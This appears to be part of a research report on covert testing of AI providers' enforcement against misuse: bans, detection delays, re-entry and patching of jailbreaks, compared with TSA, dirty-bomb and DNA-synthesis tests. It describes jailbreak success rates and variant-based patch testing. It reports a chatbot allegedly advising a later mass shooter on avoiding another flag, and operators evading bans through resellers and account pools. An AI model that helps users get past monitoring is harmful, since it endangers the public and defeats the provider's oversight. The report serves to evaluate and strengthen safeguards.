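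Repeated requests from one account don't increase the sample size either, because a hundred of them can still produce at most one initial ban. They may also influence one another. The chatbots in Steel and colleagues' audit could remember earlier conversations on the same account. The researchers found no sign in the transcripts that one attack had affected the next, but couldn't rule it out. They considered using a new account for every conversation impractical, and warned that creating thousands of accounts could violate the platforms' terms.

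### Free, paid, enterprise and API access

Test results from one kind of account may not apply to another. A consumer account usually belongs to one person, but an enterprise account may cover thousands of employees, and the provider might contact the company's administrator instead of banning anyone. An API account, which lets a developer build a model into their own software, can carry requests from many of the developer's customers, and a ban would cut off even those who did nothing wrong.

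Some customers may also have permission to do more than others. Clymer and colleagues mention giving verified virologists access to capabilities that the provider withholds from other customers, so a request that would be a violation from one account could be legitimate work from another.

Even two routes to the same company's chatbot are hard to compare. Steel and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 62% of conversations through ChatGPT's API and 38% in its free app. But the app mostly used a smaller model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model or from extra safeguards in the app. They also reached the API through the reseller OpenRouter, whose handling of the requests might have affected the results. In an enforcement test that used this route, it could also be unclear whether OpenRouter or the provider had blocked the account.

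*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. Until there is, researchers should report a separate result for each type of access they test, instead of averaging the results into a score for the whole company.

### Does a repair work beyond the reported case?

Banning a user does not repair the weakness they found, so the provider also has to fix it. To test whether it has, researchers first repeat a successful request several times, because a later refusal means little if the original worked only half the time. Before reporting the weakness, they also write close variants that use it in different words. They then try the original and the variants at fixed intervals, such as 1, 7, 30 and 90 days after the report.

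Suppose the original request works in 9 of 10 attempts before the report, and the variants work in 16 of 20. If the original no longer works a week later but the variants still work in 15 of 20 attempts, the provider has made a narrow fix, perhaps by blocking the exact wording. If the variants work in only 2 of 20, the fix is more general. Researchers should also send harmless requests on the same topic, since a provider can stop every variant by refusing to discuss the topic.

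Exempted accounts are better for repeating the reported failure, because a ban would end the series of tests early and could be mistaken for a fix.

AI researchers have already tried parts of this design. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes experiments in which a defender sees one successful jailbreak for each attack strategy, generates up to 1,000 similar ones and uses them to improve the safeguards. The most effective defence retrained a filter on these examples and improved as their number grew, so a single report can lead to a fairly general fix. The experimenters averaged success rates across familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack. A patching test should report the two rates separately, because a narrow fix could lower the average without stopping unfamiliar attacks. Clymer and colleagues also propose giving edited versions of a jailbreak to several testers, mainly to get a more reliable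 estimate when jailbreaks are rare.

A new model release can look like a fix for a reported failure. During Steel and colleagues' audit, Google released a new version of Gemini, and the researchers repeated their API tests on it. The attacks' overall success rate barely changed, rising from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks seeking self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those seeking bullying messages rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Someone who had reported the self-harm failure just before the release might have thought the report led to the improvement.

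Researchers can test whether a report or a general update led to a fix by finding two similar failures, reporting one at random immediately, and waiting two weeks to report the other. If both disappear before the second report, a general update is a likely explanation. The delay is acceptable only for failures that could do little harm in that time.

### Which parts are new to AI testing?

The plan combines published AI work with methods from other fields:

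| Part of the plan | Origin |
|---|---|
| Turning a policy into a testable requirement | Guidance from UK AISI |
| Escalating sanctions and notices in place of bans | A proposal by Clymer and colleagues for a hypothetical developer |
| Repeated attempts and comparison of access routes | Steel and colleagues' audit of real chatbots |
| Patching tests with variants | The *Rapid Response* experiments and Clymer and colleagues' proposal |
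| Persona, fixed script and real payment | Mystery shopping and test purchases |
| Matched harmless accounts | Paired testing |
| Account history | Sock-puppet studies of social media |
| Comparison of exempted and covert accounts | Comparisons of announced and unannounced inspections |
| Correction for shared operators | Surveys and trials that sample people in groups |

Wang and colleagues recommend that some red teamers behave like ordinary users, which is close to the idea of harmless accounts. The logic of the methods from other fields is sound, but their settings are guesses when applied to AI services. For example, four weeks of account history might be more than enough for one provider's monitoring and far too little for another's. A small pilot could compare several lengths before the main test.

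### What the report should contain

The report should give the number of accounts and outcomes in each group, the type of access, the dates, and any model changes the researchers noticed. It should also account for every test they excluded. Only about 58% of the attacks Steel and colleagues attempted produced valid runs. They discarded the rest for reasons such as the attacking model using the wrong language or revealing that it was running a test. In an enforcement test, researchers should set the exclusion rules before they see any bans, because dropping accounts that "behaved oddly" could remove the ones the provider caught.

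Wang and colleagues also want red teams to describe how their test differs from a real attack, including in the attackers' skill, resources and motivation. In this test, the fraudster hides nothing and never messages a victim. Because no victim can complain to the provider, the test may underestimate how often the provider catches fraudsters whose scams are already under way.

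## How are detection, banning and return measured?

The provider in the scam example banned 40% of the covert violators within seven days. That figure would be the same whether the bans came on the first day or the last, and it doesn't show what the model wrote in the meantime or whether the banned users came back. Researchers need separate measures for speed, harm and return.

The measures of speed start at an account's first clear violation, at time v. If the provider first flags the account at time d and cuts off its access at time b, then

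time to detection = d − v

time to ban = b − v

The time between detection and the ban, b − d, is how long the provider takes to act on what it has found. Researchers should decide in advance which request counts as the first violation, which sets v. In a script that escalates gradually, moving v by two days would change every delay measured from v by two days.

Harm is the number of forbidden answers the account receives between v and b. Return has its own formula:

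re-entry rate = (banned users who regain working access within w days) / (banned users followed for w days)

The result has to include the period w, because a user who stays away for a week may return within a month. An account doesn't count as working access if the provider blocks it before it receives an answer.

### What an outsider can see

| Measure | What a tester can observe | What only the provider's records show |
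|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Nothing, unless the provider sends a warning | The date of the first flag |
| Time to ban | The date of the notice or lockout | The reason for the ban |
| Harmful output before the ban | Every answer the account received | Whether the provider logged those answers |
| Re-entry rate | Whether the test's own operators got back in | Whether the provider linked the new account to the old one |

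Providers usually don't tell users when they flag an account. A refusal doesn't prove that an account was flagged, since a model can refuse because of its training without alerting any reviewer. A provider can also flag an account while the model continues to answer it. If the violations lead to a ban, an outsider knows only that detection came no later than the ban. If there is no ban, the outsider can't tell whether the provider missed the account or flagged it and let it continue.

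Even a visible ban may have an unrelated cause. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes two researchers who used Claude to work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through because it is designed to keep novices from making known weapons. The company banned the researchers for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. An outsider who saw only the date of the bans could wrongly credit the biological safeguards.

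Researchers running a covert test are better placed than the provider to measure re-entry. A provider can count only the returning users it recognises, and the rest look like new customers. If 50 of 100 banned users regain access and the provider later connects five of them to their old accounts, it will calculate a re-entry rate of 5% when the true rate is 50%. The researchers know which accounts belong to the same person, so they can calculate the true rate for their own operators.

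### Harm before the ban

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, and the law didn't require it to. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of the same report, describes a user who got detailed instructions for making the toxin ricin and later wrote of planning to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended that account too.

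Measuring only whether the provider eventually acted would count every one of these suspensions as a success, even if the user had already received a recipe. The summaries give no dates for the answers or the suspensions, so nobody can calculate a time to ban from them. The number of people who asked is also uncertain. As Pearl (2026) points out in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, the Journal doesn't fully explain how the requests came to light, and the figure can't include requests that went unnoticed.

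A provider that bans violators quickly can still give them more harmful answers than one that bans them slowly. Suppose two providers each have violators who make three harmful requests a day. The first provider bans each violator after two days, but by then its model has answered five of the violator's six requests. The second takes ten days, and its model answers one of 30 requests. The first provider has a better time to ban, even though each of its violators received five times as many harmful answers.

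The count alone isn't enough either, because the second provider's single answer might be a complete recipe. For misuse of this kind, the most useful figure is the share of accounts that received at least one seriously harmful answer before losing access. Other misuse depends on volume. Even a late ban hinders a fraudster who needs a new message for every victim, so for fraud it makes sense to count all the answers.

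### Accounts that leave the test early

Some test accounts leave the test before the provider bans them or the test ends. An operator may fall ill, or the white cell may withdraw an account for an unrelated reason. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from medical research, uses data from these accounts up to the day they leave.

Take ten accounts that researchers plan to follow for 14 days. The provider bans one on day 2, one on day 3 and one on day 5. The testers withdraw two on day 4, and the other five are still active on day 14. On each day with a ban, the method divides the number of bans, k, by the number of accounts still in the test, n. It then multiplies the shares that survived each of those days:

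S(t) = ∏ (1 − kᵢ/nᵢ), over all ban days up to t

| Day | Event | Accounts in the test just before | Share that keeps access that day | Estimated share still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One ban | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | One ban | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | Two withdrawals | 8 | 8/8 | 80% |
| 5 | One ban | 6 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 14 | End of test | 5 | 5/5 | 67% |

The estimated share banned by day 14 is therefore 33%. Dividing the three bans by all ten accounts gives 30%, which is too low because this method assumes that the provider would not have banned either of the two withdrawn accounts in the remaining ten days. Excluding those two accounts gives three in eight, or 37.5%, which is too high because this method ignores that both survived the first three days, when the provider banned two others.

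The estimate assumes that the withdrawn accounts would have faced the same risk of a ban as those that stayed. That is plausible if the testers withdrew them because an operator fell ill, but not if they did so because the provider had just sent a warning. The data alone can't show whether the assumption holds. The true figure for these ten accounts is 50% if the provider would have banned both withdrawn accounts, and 30% if it would have banned neither. The method also assumes that the accounts are independent. Even if they are, ten accounts is a very small sample, and a simple 95% interval runs from about 2% to 65%.

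It would be misleading to report only the average time to ban for the accounts the provider banned. In this example it is 3.3 days, which sounds fast, but it excludes the seven accounts without a ban. A provider could improve this average by catching only the most blatant violators and ignoring everyone else. The median across all ten accounts has no value yet, because fewer than half lost access. A better summary is the average number of days an account keeps access during the 14 days, which is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve:

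2 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.667 = 10.5 days

### When the provider bans nobody

A test with no bans still sets a limit on how often the provider bans such accounts. If each of 40 independent accounts has a probability p of a ban during the test, the chance that all 40 escape is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

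If none of 40 test accounts is banned, the ban probability is unlikely to be above about 7%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of accounts, gives 7.5%. This result would refute a claim that the provider bans most such users, but it couldn't distinguish a provider that never bans them from one that bans one in 20. To bring the upper bound below 1%, researchers would need about 300 accounts without a ban.

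The calculation assumes that every account has the same chance of a ban, that every account stays in the test for the full period, and, most importantly, that bans are independent. If eight people ran five accounts each, correcting for shared operators, again with ρ at 0.3, would reduce the 40 accounts to about 18 and raise the upper bound to about 15%. In either case, the bound covers only bans, and the provider may have silently flagged all 40 accounts.

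### How bans and returns combine

A banned user who returns gets the active days of the new account as well. Let L be the average number of days on which an account can be misused before its ban, and r the chance that the user returns after each ban. The user has one account to begin with, a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. The expected number of accounts is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), so

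expected active days = L / (1 − r)

With ten active days per account and an 80% chance of returning after each ban, a user gets an expected 10/0.2 = 50 active days. Halving the time to ban reduces this to 5/0.2 = 25 days. Halving the chance of return to 40% reduces it to 10/0.6, or about 17 days. In this example, halving the chance of return reduces active days more than halving the time to ban.

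Halving the time to ban (L) always halves the total, but halving the chance of return (r) cuts the total by half or more only when r is at least two-thirds. At a 20% chance of return, a user gets 12.5 days. Halving the time to ban would cut that to 6.25 days, while halving the chance of return would cut it only to about 11. A provider therefore needs at least a rough estimate of r to decide which problem to work on first.

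The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The provider eventually bans every account.
- The user has one account at a time.
- The chance of return is the same after every ban.
- A new account lasts as long on average as the one before it.

The last assumption could be wrong in either direction, because a provider that recognises a returning user may act sooner, but the user may have learned from the first ban how to avoid another.

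### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI then banned it, the letter said, but decided that the conversations didn't show the credible and imminent planning that would justify telling the police. According to a lawsuit covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning."

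Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for finding people who return after a ban, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that she was using the second account soon after the ban and continued until the day of the attack. It describes conversations about firearms, explosives and school shootings, and says the chatbot advised her on how to avoid another flag. The article relies on three unnamed sources and chat material that the reporter reviewed. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) cautions that the magazine doesn't disclose its sources. In November the magazine published more exchanges, in which the chatbot gave advice on a 3D-printed ammunition device, according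 to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). Victims and their families are suing OpenAI, which denies their allegations.

In a monthly total of bans, the first account would count as a success, but its time to ban is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published the date of the first violation. If the magazine's report is right, the second account went about eight months without a ban, and its use ended because of the attack, not because of anything OpenAI did. The 50-day calculation assumes that the provider eventually bans every account, so it would badly underestimate this user's access.

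One case can't establish a re-entry rate, and OpenAI may stop many other banned users from returning. In the letter, O'Leary promises better detection of repeat violators and regular reviews of the thresholds for flagging violence. She also says OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police. But the letter gives no current re-entry rate or target, so outsiders have nothing to check the promised improvement against.

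### Thousands of accounts at once

Some operators have so many accounts that a single ban hardly affects them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It attributes the campaigns to the companies partly using technical data that outsiders can't check.

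The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, but usage varied widely. Moonshot AI, one of the companies, had more than 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. Anthropic doesn't report how long the accounts lasted, so the time to ban can't be calculated from the exchanges per account.

It does report that a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost. For such a network, the number of working accounts is more informative than the return of any one user. If the operator opens a accounts a day and each lasts L days on average, the network settles at

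N = a × L

If an operator opens 500 accounts a day and each lasts ten days, the operator has about 5,000 accounts at any time. The provider can halve that number by banning accounts after five days instead of ten, or by blocking half of the new sign-ups. Banning a large batch on one day reduces the number only temporarily if the operator keeps opening accounts at the same rate and they still last ten days.

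Anthropic's later threat report describes how quickly operators returned after being banned. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. In another case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and its operator returned "within days". A single ban looks weak in these cases, but they don't show how many operators gave up after one.

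**Resold access.** A banned person may not need a new account if they can buy access through a reseller. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes resellers who steal accounts or get them by abusing free credits, then pass customers' requests through those accounts. Some offer discounts of 70% to 90%, and one had nearly 900 active users. Anthropic traced one suspicious account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

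Resold and stolen accounts make the re-entry rate harder to measure. If researchers count only new accounts in a banned person's name, they miss anyone who returns through a reseller. Banning a reseller's account also cuts off many people at once, some of whom may not have misused the model. If the account is stolen, its real owner may lose access too. Researchers should therefore report accounts, users and operators separately where they can tell them apart.

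The low prices are weak evidence that bans haven't made replacement access scarce, because resellers could also charge little if they were selling stolen accounts or free credits that they got for little or nothing. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of fraud and so benefits if the problem looks large. He counts more than 105,000 attempts to sign up at an AI video company in one month but doesn't give the share that succeeded.

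### Why ban totals give no rate

Providers publish the number of accounts they ban or the campaigns they stop, but not the number of violators they miss. If V accounts violate the rules, the provider bans a share q of them, and it wrongly bans F others, the published total is

B = qV + F

Readers see only the total number of bans, B. If no bans were wrongful, a total of 1,000 could mean the provider caught 80% of 1,250 violators or 10% of 10,000. An increase in the total could come from better detection, more misuse, a stricter policy or more wrongful bans. It could also come from one operator with many accounts. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report, for example, belonged to campaigns by three companies.

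Threat reports are also limited because their authors choose which cases to include. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. One search in the report is closer to a systematic count. It covered 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search couldn't count projects whose connection to those institutions Anthropic had missed.

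A covert test can estimate q, the share of violating accounts that a provider bans, much as tests of social platforms estimate the share of known violations that a platform removes. If a provider bans 40% of test accounts that ask for scam messages, and 1,000 real accounts for the same offence over a comparable period, there are about 2,500 real violators. This assumes that no bans are wrongful and that real fraudsters are as likely to be caught as the testers. If they are half as likely to be caught, there are about 5,000.

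Providers can roughly estimate how much misuse they detect without a covert test by comparing two sources. For example, victims' complaints might identify 100 scam accounts, of which the provider's classifiers had already flagged 40, which suggests that the classifiers catch about 40% of scammers. That figure is probably too high, because blatant scammers are more likely both to trigger a classifier and to provoke a complaint, while careful ones may appear in neither source.

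## What have covert tests of airports, licensing bodies and DNA suppliers found?

Housing testers make an enquiry but don't sign a contract. In three other series of covert tests, testers attempted the forbidden act itself. They tried to carry mock weapons through airport checkpoints, buy radioactive material with forged licences, and order DNA from a pandemic virus. Most of the reported attempts succeeded. For the airport tests, a long public record also shows whether the tested agency fixed the weaknesses.

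### Seventy attempts at airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and baggage at about 450 US airports. The inspector general's office at its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), can audit and inspect the department's programmes. In the office's covert tests, investigators pose as passengers, and a checkpoint fails if they get simulated weapons or explosives past the screeners.

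In 2015 screeners failed 67 of 70 such tests, or 96%, according to HSToday, a news site that covers homeland security. The public can't check that figure because the official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing* (2015), leaves out the number of tests, the airports and the results, which the government treats as classified or sensitive. The tests covered body scanners, their software and the screeners who use them, according to the summary.

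Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress that the results were consistent across every airport. His investigators tested checkpoints as a whole, under real conditions, and found failures in technology, procedures and human judgement.

Roth said the 2015 testers had no special knowledge or training, according to Techdirt's *TSA: Terrible At Security But Finally Willing To Work On Its Problems*, so the test was closer to one with a novice persona. In 2013 TSA's head, John Pistole, had answered bad results by describing the agency's own testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, as Good Morning America recalled in its report on the 2015 tests. If that were true of the 2015 testers, their success would reveal little about the risk from an ordinary attacker.

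The inspector general's office has tested other parts of airport security as well. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations*, told Congress about four rounds and what TSA had done since:

| Report | What the office tested | Airports | Recommendations | Closed by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Checked baggage | Not given | 5 | 4 |
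| September 2015 | Body scanners and screeners | Not given | 1 | 1 |
| September 2017 | Checkpoints | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| February 2019 | Access to secure areas | 9 | 6 | 0 |

TSA accepted all the recommendations in the 2014, 2017 and 2019 reports. By June 2019 it had closed six of the 20 recommendations in the table, although the newest were only four months old.

Proving that screening has improved takes a repeat test, not just a closed recommendation. The office tested checked baggage in 2009 and again in 2014, and found no improvement even though TSA had spent $540 million on baggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training in between.

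The evidence for checkpoints is weaker. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reports that a source told ABC News the failure rate in the 2017 round was around 80%. That is lower than the earlier 96%, but outsiders don't know how many tests the investigators ran or whether they used the same methods.

### What happened to the findings

TSA also runs its own covert tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined whether these tests led to fixes. GAO had warned in 2008 that TSA briefed its leaders on the results but had no systematic process for acting on the recommendations.

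TSA created such a process in 2015. By September 2018 its inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses, and the process had not fixed any of them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). TSA had closed one after two years because the office concerned had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Three of those had gone four, five and seven months without anyone in charge of fixing them.

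TSA officials said some repairs were delayed because they needed new technology or the cooperation of several offices, and others stalled when leaders or staff changed. In some cases the agency introduced temporary measures while it worked on a permanent repair. GAO partly blamed the process, which had no deadlines for each step and no procedure for escalating stalled cases.

A test of a whole system is especially likely to find problems that nobody takes responsibility for fixing. If a mock bomb gets through, the fault may lie with the scanner, the written procedure or the screener, and a different office may be responsible for each. An AI provider would have the same difficulty if a covert account stayed open because the classifier flagged it late and the review team had a backlog. The white cell could reduce this risk by naming, before the test starts, a manager who must deal with the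 findings.

Testers also have to identify the cause of a failure correctly. In TSA's tests of its screeners, testers attributed each failure to one of three shortcomings in the screener: a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking a step seriously enough. GAO watched testers use this system and found that they chose one cause by default whenever they had ruled out the other two. A fix based on such a guess could easily miss the real problem.

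Some of TSA's covert test results were unreliable. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests and found that checkpoint screeners did better when local airport staff ran the test than when a team from headquarters did. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during testing.

TSA agreed to all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO later recorded each as implemented. Under the revised process, TSA must name an owner for each weakness and set out a plan within 60 days. Each weakness also has a senior sponsor, and leaders review progress every quarter. In March 2020 TSA began Index Testing, a programme that uses standard test items, specially trained teams and a sample of airports meant to represent the whole country. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) describes new screener training that TSA developed partly in response to covert tests.

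These changes improve how TSA tests for and tracks its weaknesses. The public can't tell whether screeners now catch more weapons, because the detection rates are still secret.

### The 2025 shoe finding

A finding from the inspector general's next round of tests stalled even though a legal deadline applied. In July 2025 DHS let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Investigators then tested the checkpoints covertly and found that TSA's scanners couldn't screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). The inspector general flagged the problem as urgent in a rare "Seven-Day Letter" to the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem.

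CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports from internal correspondence that DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not see what it was. The inspector general's office issued its final report on 1 November 2025, and DHS had 90 days to state whether it agreed and what it would do. Noem told lawmakers that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. On 4 March 2026 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

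Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO had been unable to get the report or speak to TSA staff about it, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. Cuffari complained to Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office's work. The department's top lawyer had warned him that telling Congress about problems with access could amount to "bad faith". When DHS changed the rule, it argued that new technology and other layers of security would keep passengers safe. Because the results are classified, outsiders can't judge that claim or compare the 2025 round with earlier ones.

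It makes sense to keep some results secret, since a list of items that get past a scanner would help an attacker. But the number of attempts, the failure rate and the date of a repair are usually much less useful to one. An AI provider could publish these and withhold the requests that worked. It would also need to decide before the test who will see the full results, because people who expect an embarrassing finding have a reason to restrict access to it later.

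### Radioactive material from two vendors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses people and organisations in the US to possess radioactive materials. A licence limits the type and quantity its holder may have. Quantities range from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. GAO tested whether vendors would notice a forged licence. It had authority from Congress and reported to the chairman of the House homeland security committee.

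GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how its investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from each of two vendors. The control failed when the vendors accepted the forged licences. To keep the test safe, the investigators paid for the shipments but refused them on delivery, so the material went back to the vendors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*.

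The orders succeeded because purchases of this size faced weaker checks than larger ones. HSToday notes that a category 3 quantity could still cause billions of dollars of damage in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. The two orders also showed that a buyer might be able to assemble a category 2 quantity from smaller purchases. A vendor that sees only its own sale can't detect this, just as an AI provider that reviews accounts one at a time may miss one operator using several accounts.

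Two successful purchases prove that the weakness existed, but they can't show how common it was. If two randomly chosen vendors both fail, the standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still extends down to about 16%. GAO didn't need a precise rate for its argument, because a terrorist needs only a few willing vendors.

GAO wanted the NRC to immediately require vendors to verify category 3 licences, and to make licences harder to forge. An NRC executive replied that the commission took the recommendations seriously. The NRC had already begun work on a new rule, which it expected to take 18 months to two years. GAO objected that the weakness would remain until the rule took effect, according to World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud*.

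More than two years later, GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) suggested that Congress consider ordering the NRC to track all category 3 materials centrally and to strengthen the checks on licences. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the report. Unlike with some of TSA's findings, it was clear from the start who was responsible for fixing the problem, but the NRC didn't share the testers' view of how urgent it was.

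The 2024 review relied on documents and interviews, so it can't show whether a vendor would still accept a forged licence. GAO doesn't appear to have published a repeat of the purchases since then.

### The 1918 influenza fragments

Many companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily screened orders since 2009, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024). Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his students Rey Edison and Shay Toner tested how well this screening works.

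Students ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the FBI had approved the exercise and overseen the students. Outside supervision was especially important because the students, unlike GAO's investigators, took delivery of what they ordered.

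A supplier failed the test if it shipped a fragment without asking for proof of biosafety approval. According to Quillette (2026), 36 of the 38 companies shipped fragments. Only one recognised a possible hazard and asked for proof. The team concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed to stop "lightly disguised orders", according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC).

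Membership of the consortium made little difference. Twelve of the 13 members in the sample (92%) shipped the fragments, compared with 24 of the 25 other companies (96%). Each group had only one refusal, so chance could easily explain the gap. Both groups might reject an undisguised order much more often, so the result doesn't show that members' screening is useless in general.

The fragments sent in the exercise were collectively enough to make a virus, although no company sent a working one and no supplier could know what the others were sending. A supplier can fairly object that a fragment of a virus is not a weapon, and that sending one to a legitimate address is an ordinary sale. But a legitimate address doesn't prove authorisation, and Esvelt argues in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that it should be "exceedingly hard" to get this material without it. The company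 that asked for biosafety approval showed that a supplier could check for authorisation on a single order.

The objection does limit the result, because the exercise measured how suppliers treated a customer who looked legitimate. A stranger with no plausible affiliation might have had more trouble. To measure that difference, testers would have to vary the customer and the order separately.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned to stress-test DNA synthesis screening in 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes tests with different kinds of customers and with sequences that pose different levels of risk. The plan included consulting suppliers on the design, which could make them more willing to act on the results but would also warn them that tests were coming. No results or repeat of the original exercise appear to be public,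 so it is unclear whether screening has improved. IFP, a US think tank, argues that two decades of voluntary measures have not made screening widespread or effective enough.

### From a few failures to a failure rate

The 96% airport result and the 95% DNA result measure different things. The 70 airport tests all targeted one agency's procedures, whereas the 38 DNA orders went to separate companies, so the DNA result shows how widespread a weakness was across an industry.

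Neither figure is the share of real attacks that would succeed, because testers choose the attack and often choose one they expect to work. If the 70 airport tests had been a random sample of real attempts, the 95% interval would run from about 88% to 99%. More tests of the same kind would narrow that interval but would not correct for the testers' choice of attack.

To estimate an overall rate, researchers need to know how common each kind of attempt is. If a share wᵢ of real violators use method i, and a fraction pᵢ of them escape, then

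overall escape rate = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Suppose an AI provider fails to ban 18 of 20 test accounts that break its rules using a method its monitoring handles badly, and 4 of 20 that break them with ordinary requests. If 5% of real violators use that method and the rest make ordinary requests, 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.5% of violators escape a ban. Pooling the 40 accounts gives 55%, which would be right only if half of all violators used the method.

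The 90% figure still matters because violators who learn about the weakness will switch to exploiting it, and the overall rate will rise towards 90% even if the provider changes nothing. A report should therefore give the rate for each method, and an overall rate only if the researchers have evidence for how to weight the methods.

Testers can also make a system look safer than it is by choosing the wrong attacks. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that used the lanes for PreCheck, a programme that gives approved travellers lighter screening. Yet GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios TSA's Security Operations office tested in the 2017 fiscal year involved those lanes. The office had relied mainly on its staff's judgement about which steps screeners tended to get wrong. TSA's Inspection office used the risk assessment to choose its scenarios and then picked airports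 at random. An AI provider could similarly take its scripts from known cases of misuse and randomly choose which account types and times of day to test.

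## What have covert tests of online platforms found?

Social media companies enforce their rules much as AI providers do, with automated flags, human review and bans. Researchers have tested this process covertly by buying fake followers, launching bots and submitting prohibited advertisements. The results differ widely between platforms, and even between parts of the same platform.

### Five ways to audit an algorithm

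Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted the paired tests of the housing market to websites. They worried that companies could rig their algorithms unnoticed, as American Airlines once did with a booking system that favoured its own flights. They compared five designs:

| Design | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's algorithm | Companies keep it secret, and code alone rarely shows how it treats real data |
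| User audit | Ask users what they saw, or collect records they share | Users misremember, and researchers can't assign traits at random |
| Scraping audit | Send repeated automated requests and record the results | It often breaks the platform's terms, and again nothing is random |
| Sock-puppet audit | Run programs that pose as users | It puts false data into the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit many people to act as testers | Cost |

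A sock puppet gives researchers the most control. They can vary one trait at a time and study sensitive traits, such as poverty or HIV status, without asking real people to reveal them. Sandvig and colleagues still preferred the crowdsourced audit, mainly because they expected legal trouble over programs that pose as people. They also left open how much false data researchers can add before they distort the algorithm they are studying. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, later gave regulators a similar list with a sixth method, auditing a platform through its programming interface.

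The original kind of sock-puppet audit records what a platform shows to fake accounts. For *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, for example, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues built online profiles associated with particular demographic groups. An enforcement test uses similar accounts to break a rule and records how the platform responds.

If a platform removes a fake account that only observes, the researchers lose data, but in an enforcement test the removal is the result they are looking for. Its cause may be unclear, as with bans on AI services, because a fake account that posts forbidden material breaks at least two rules.

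### Buying 30,000 fake accounts' worth of attention

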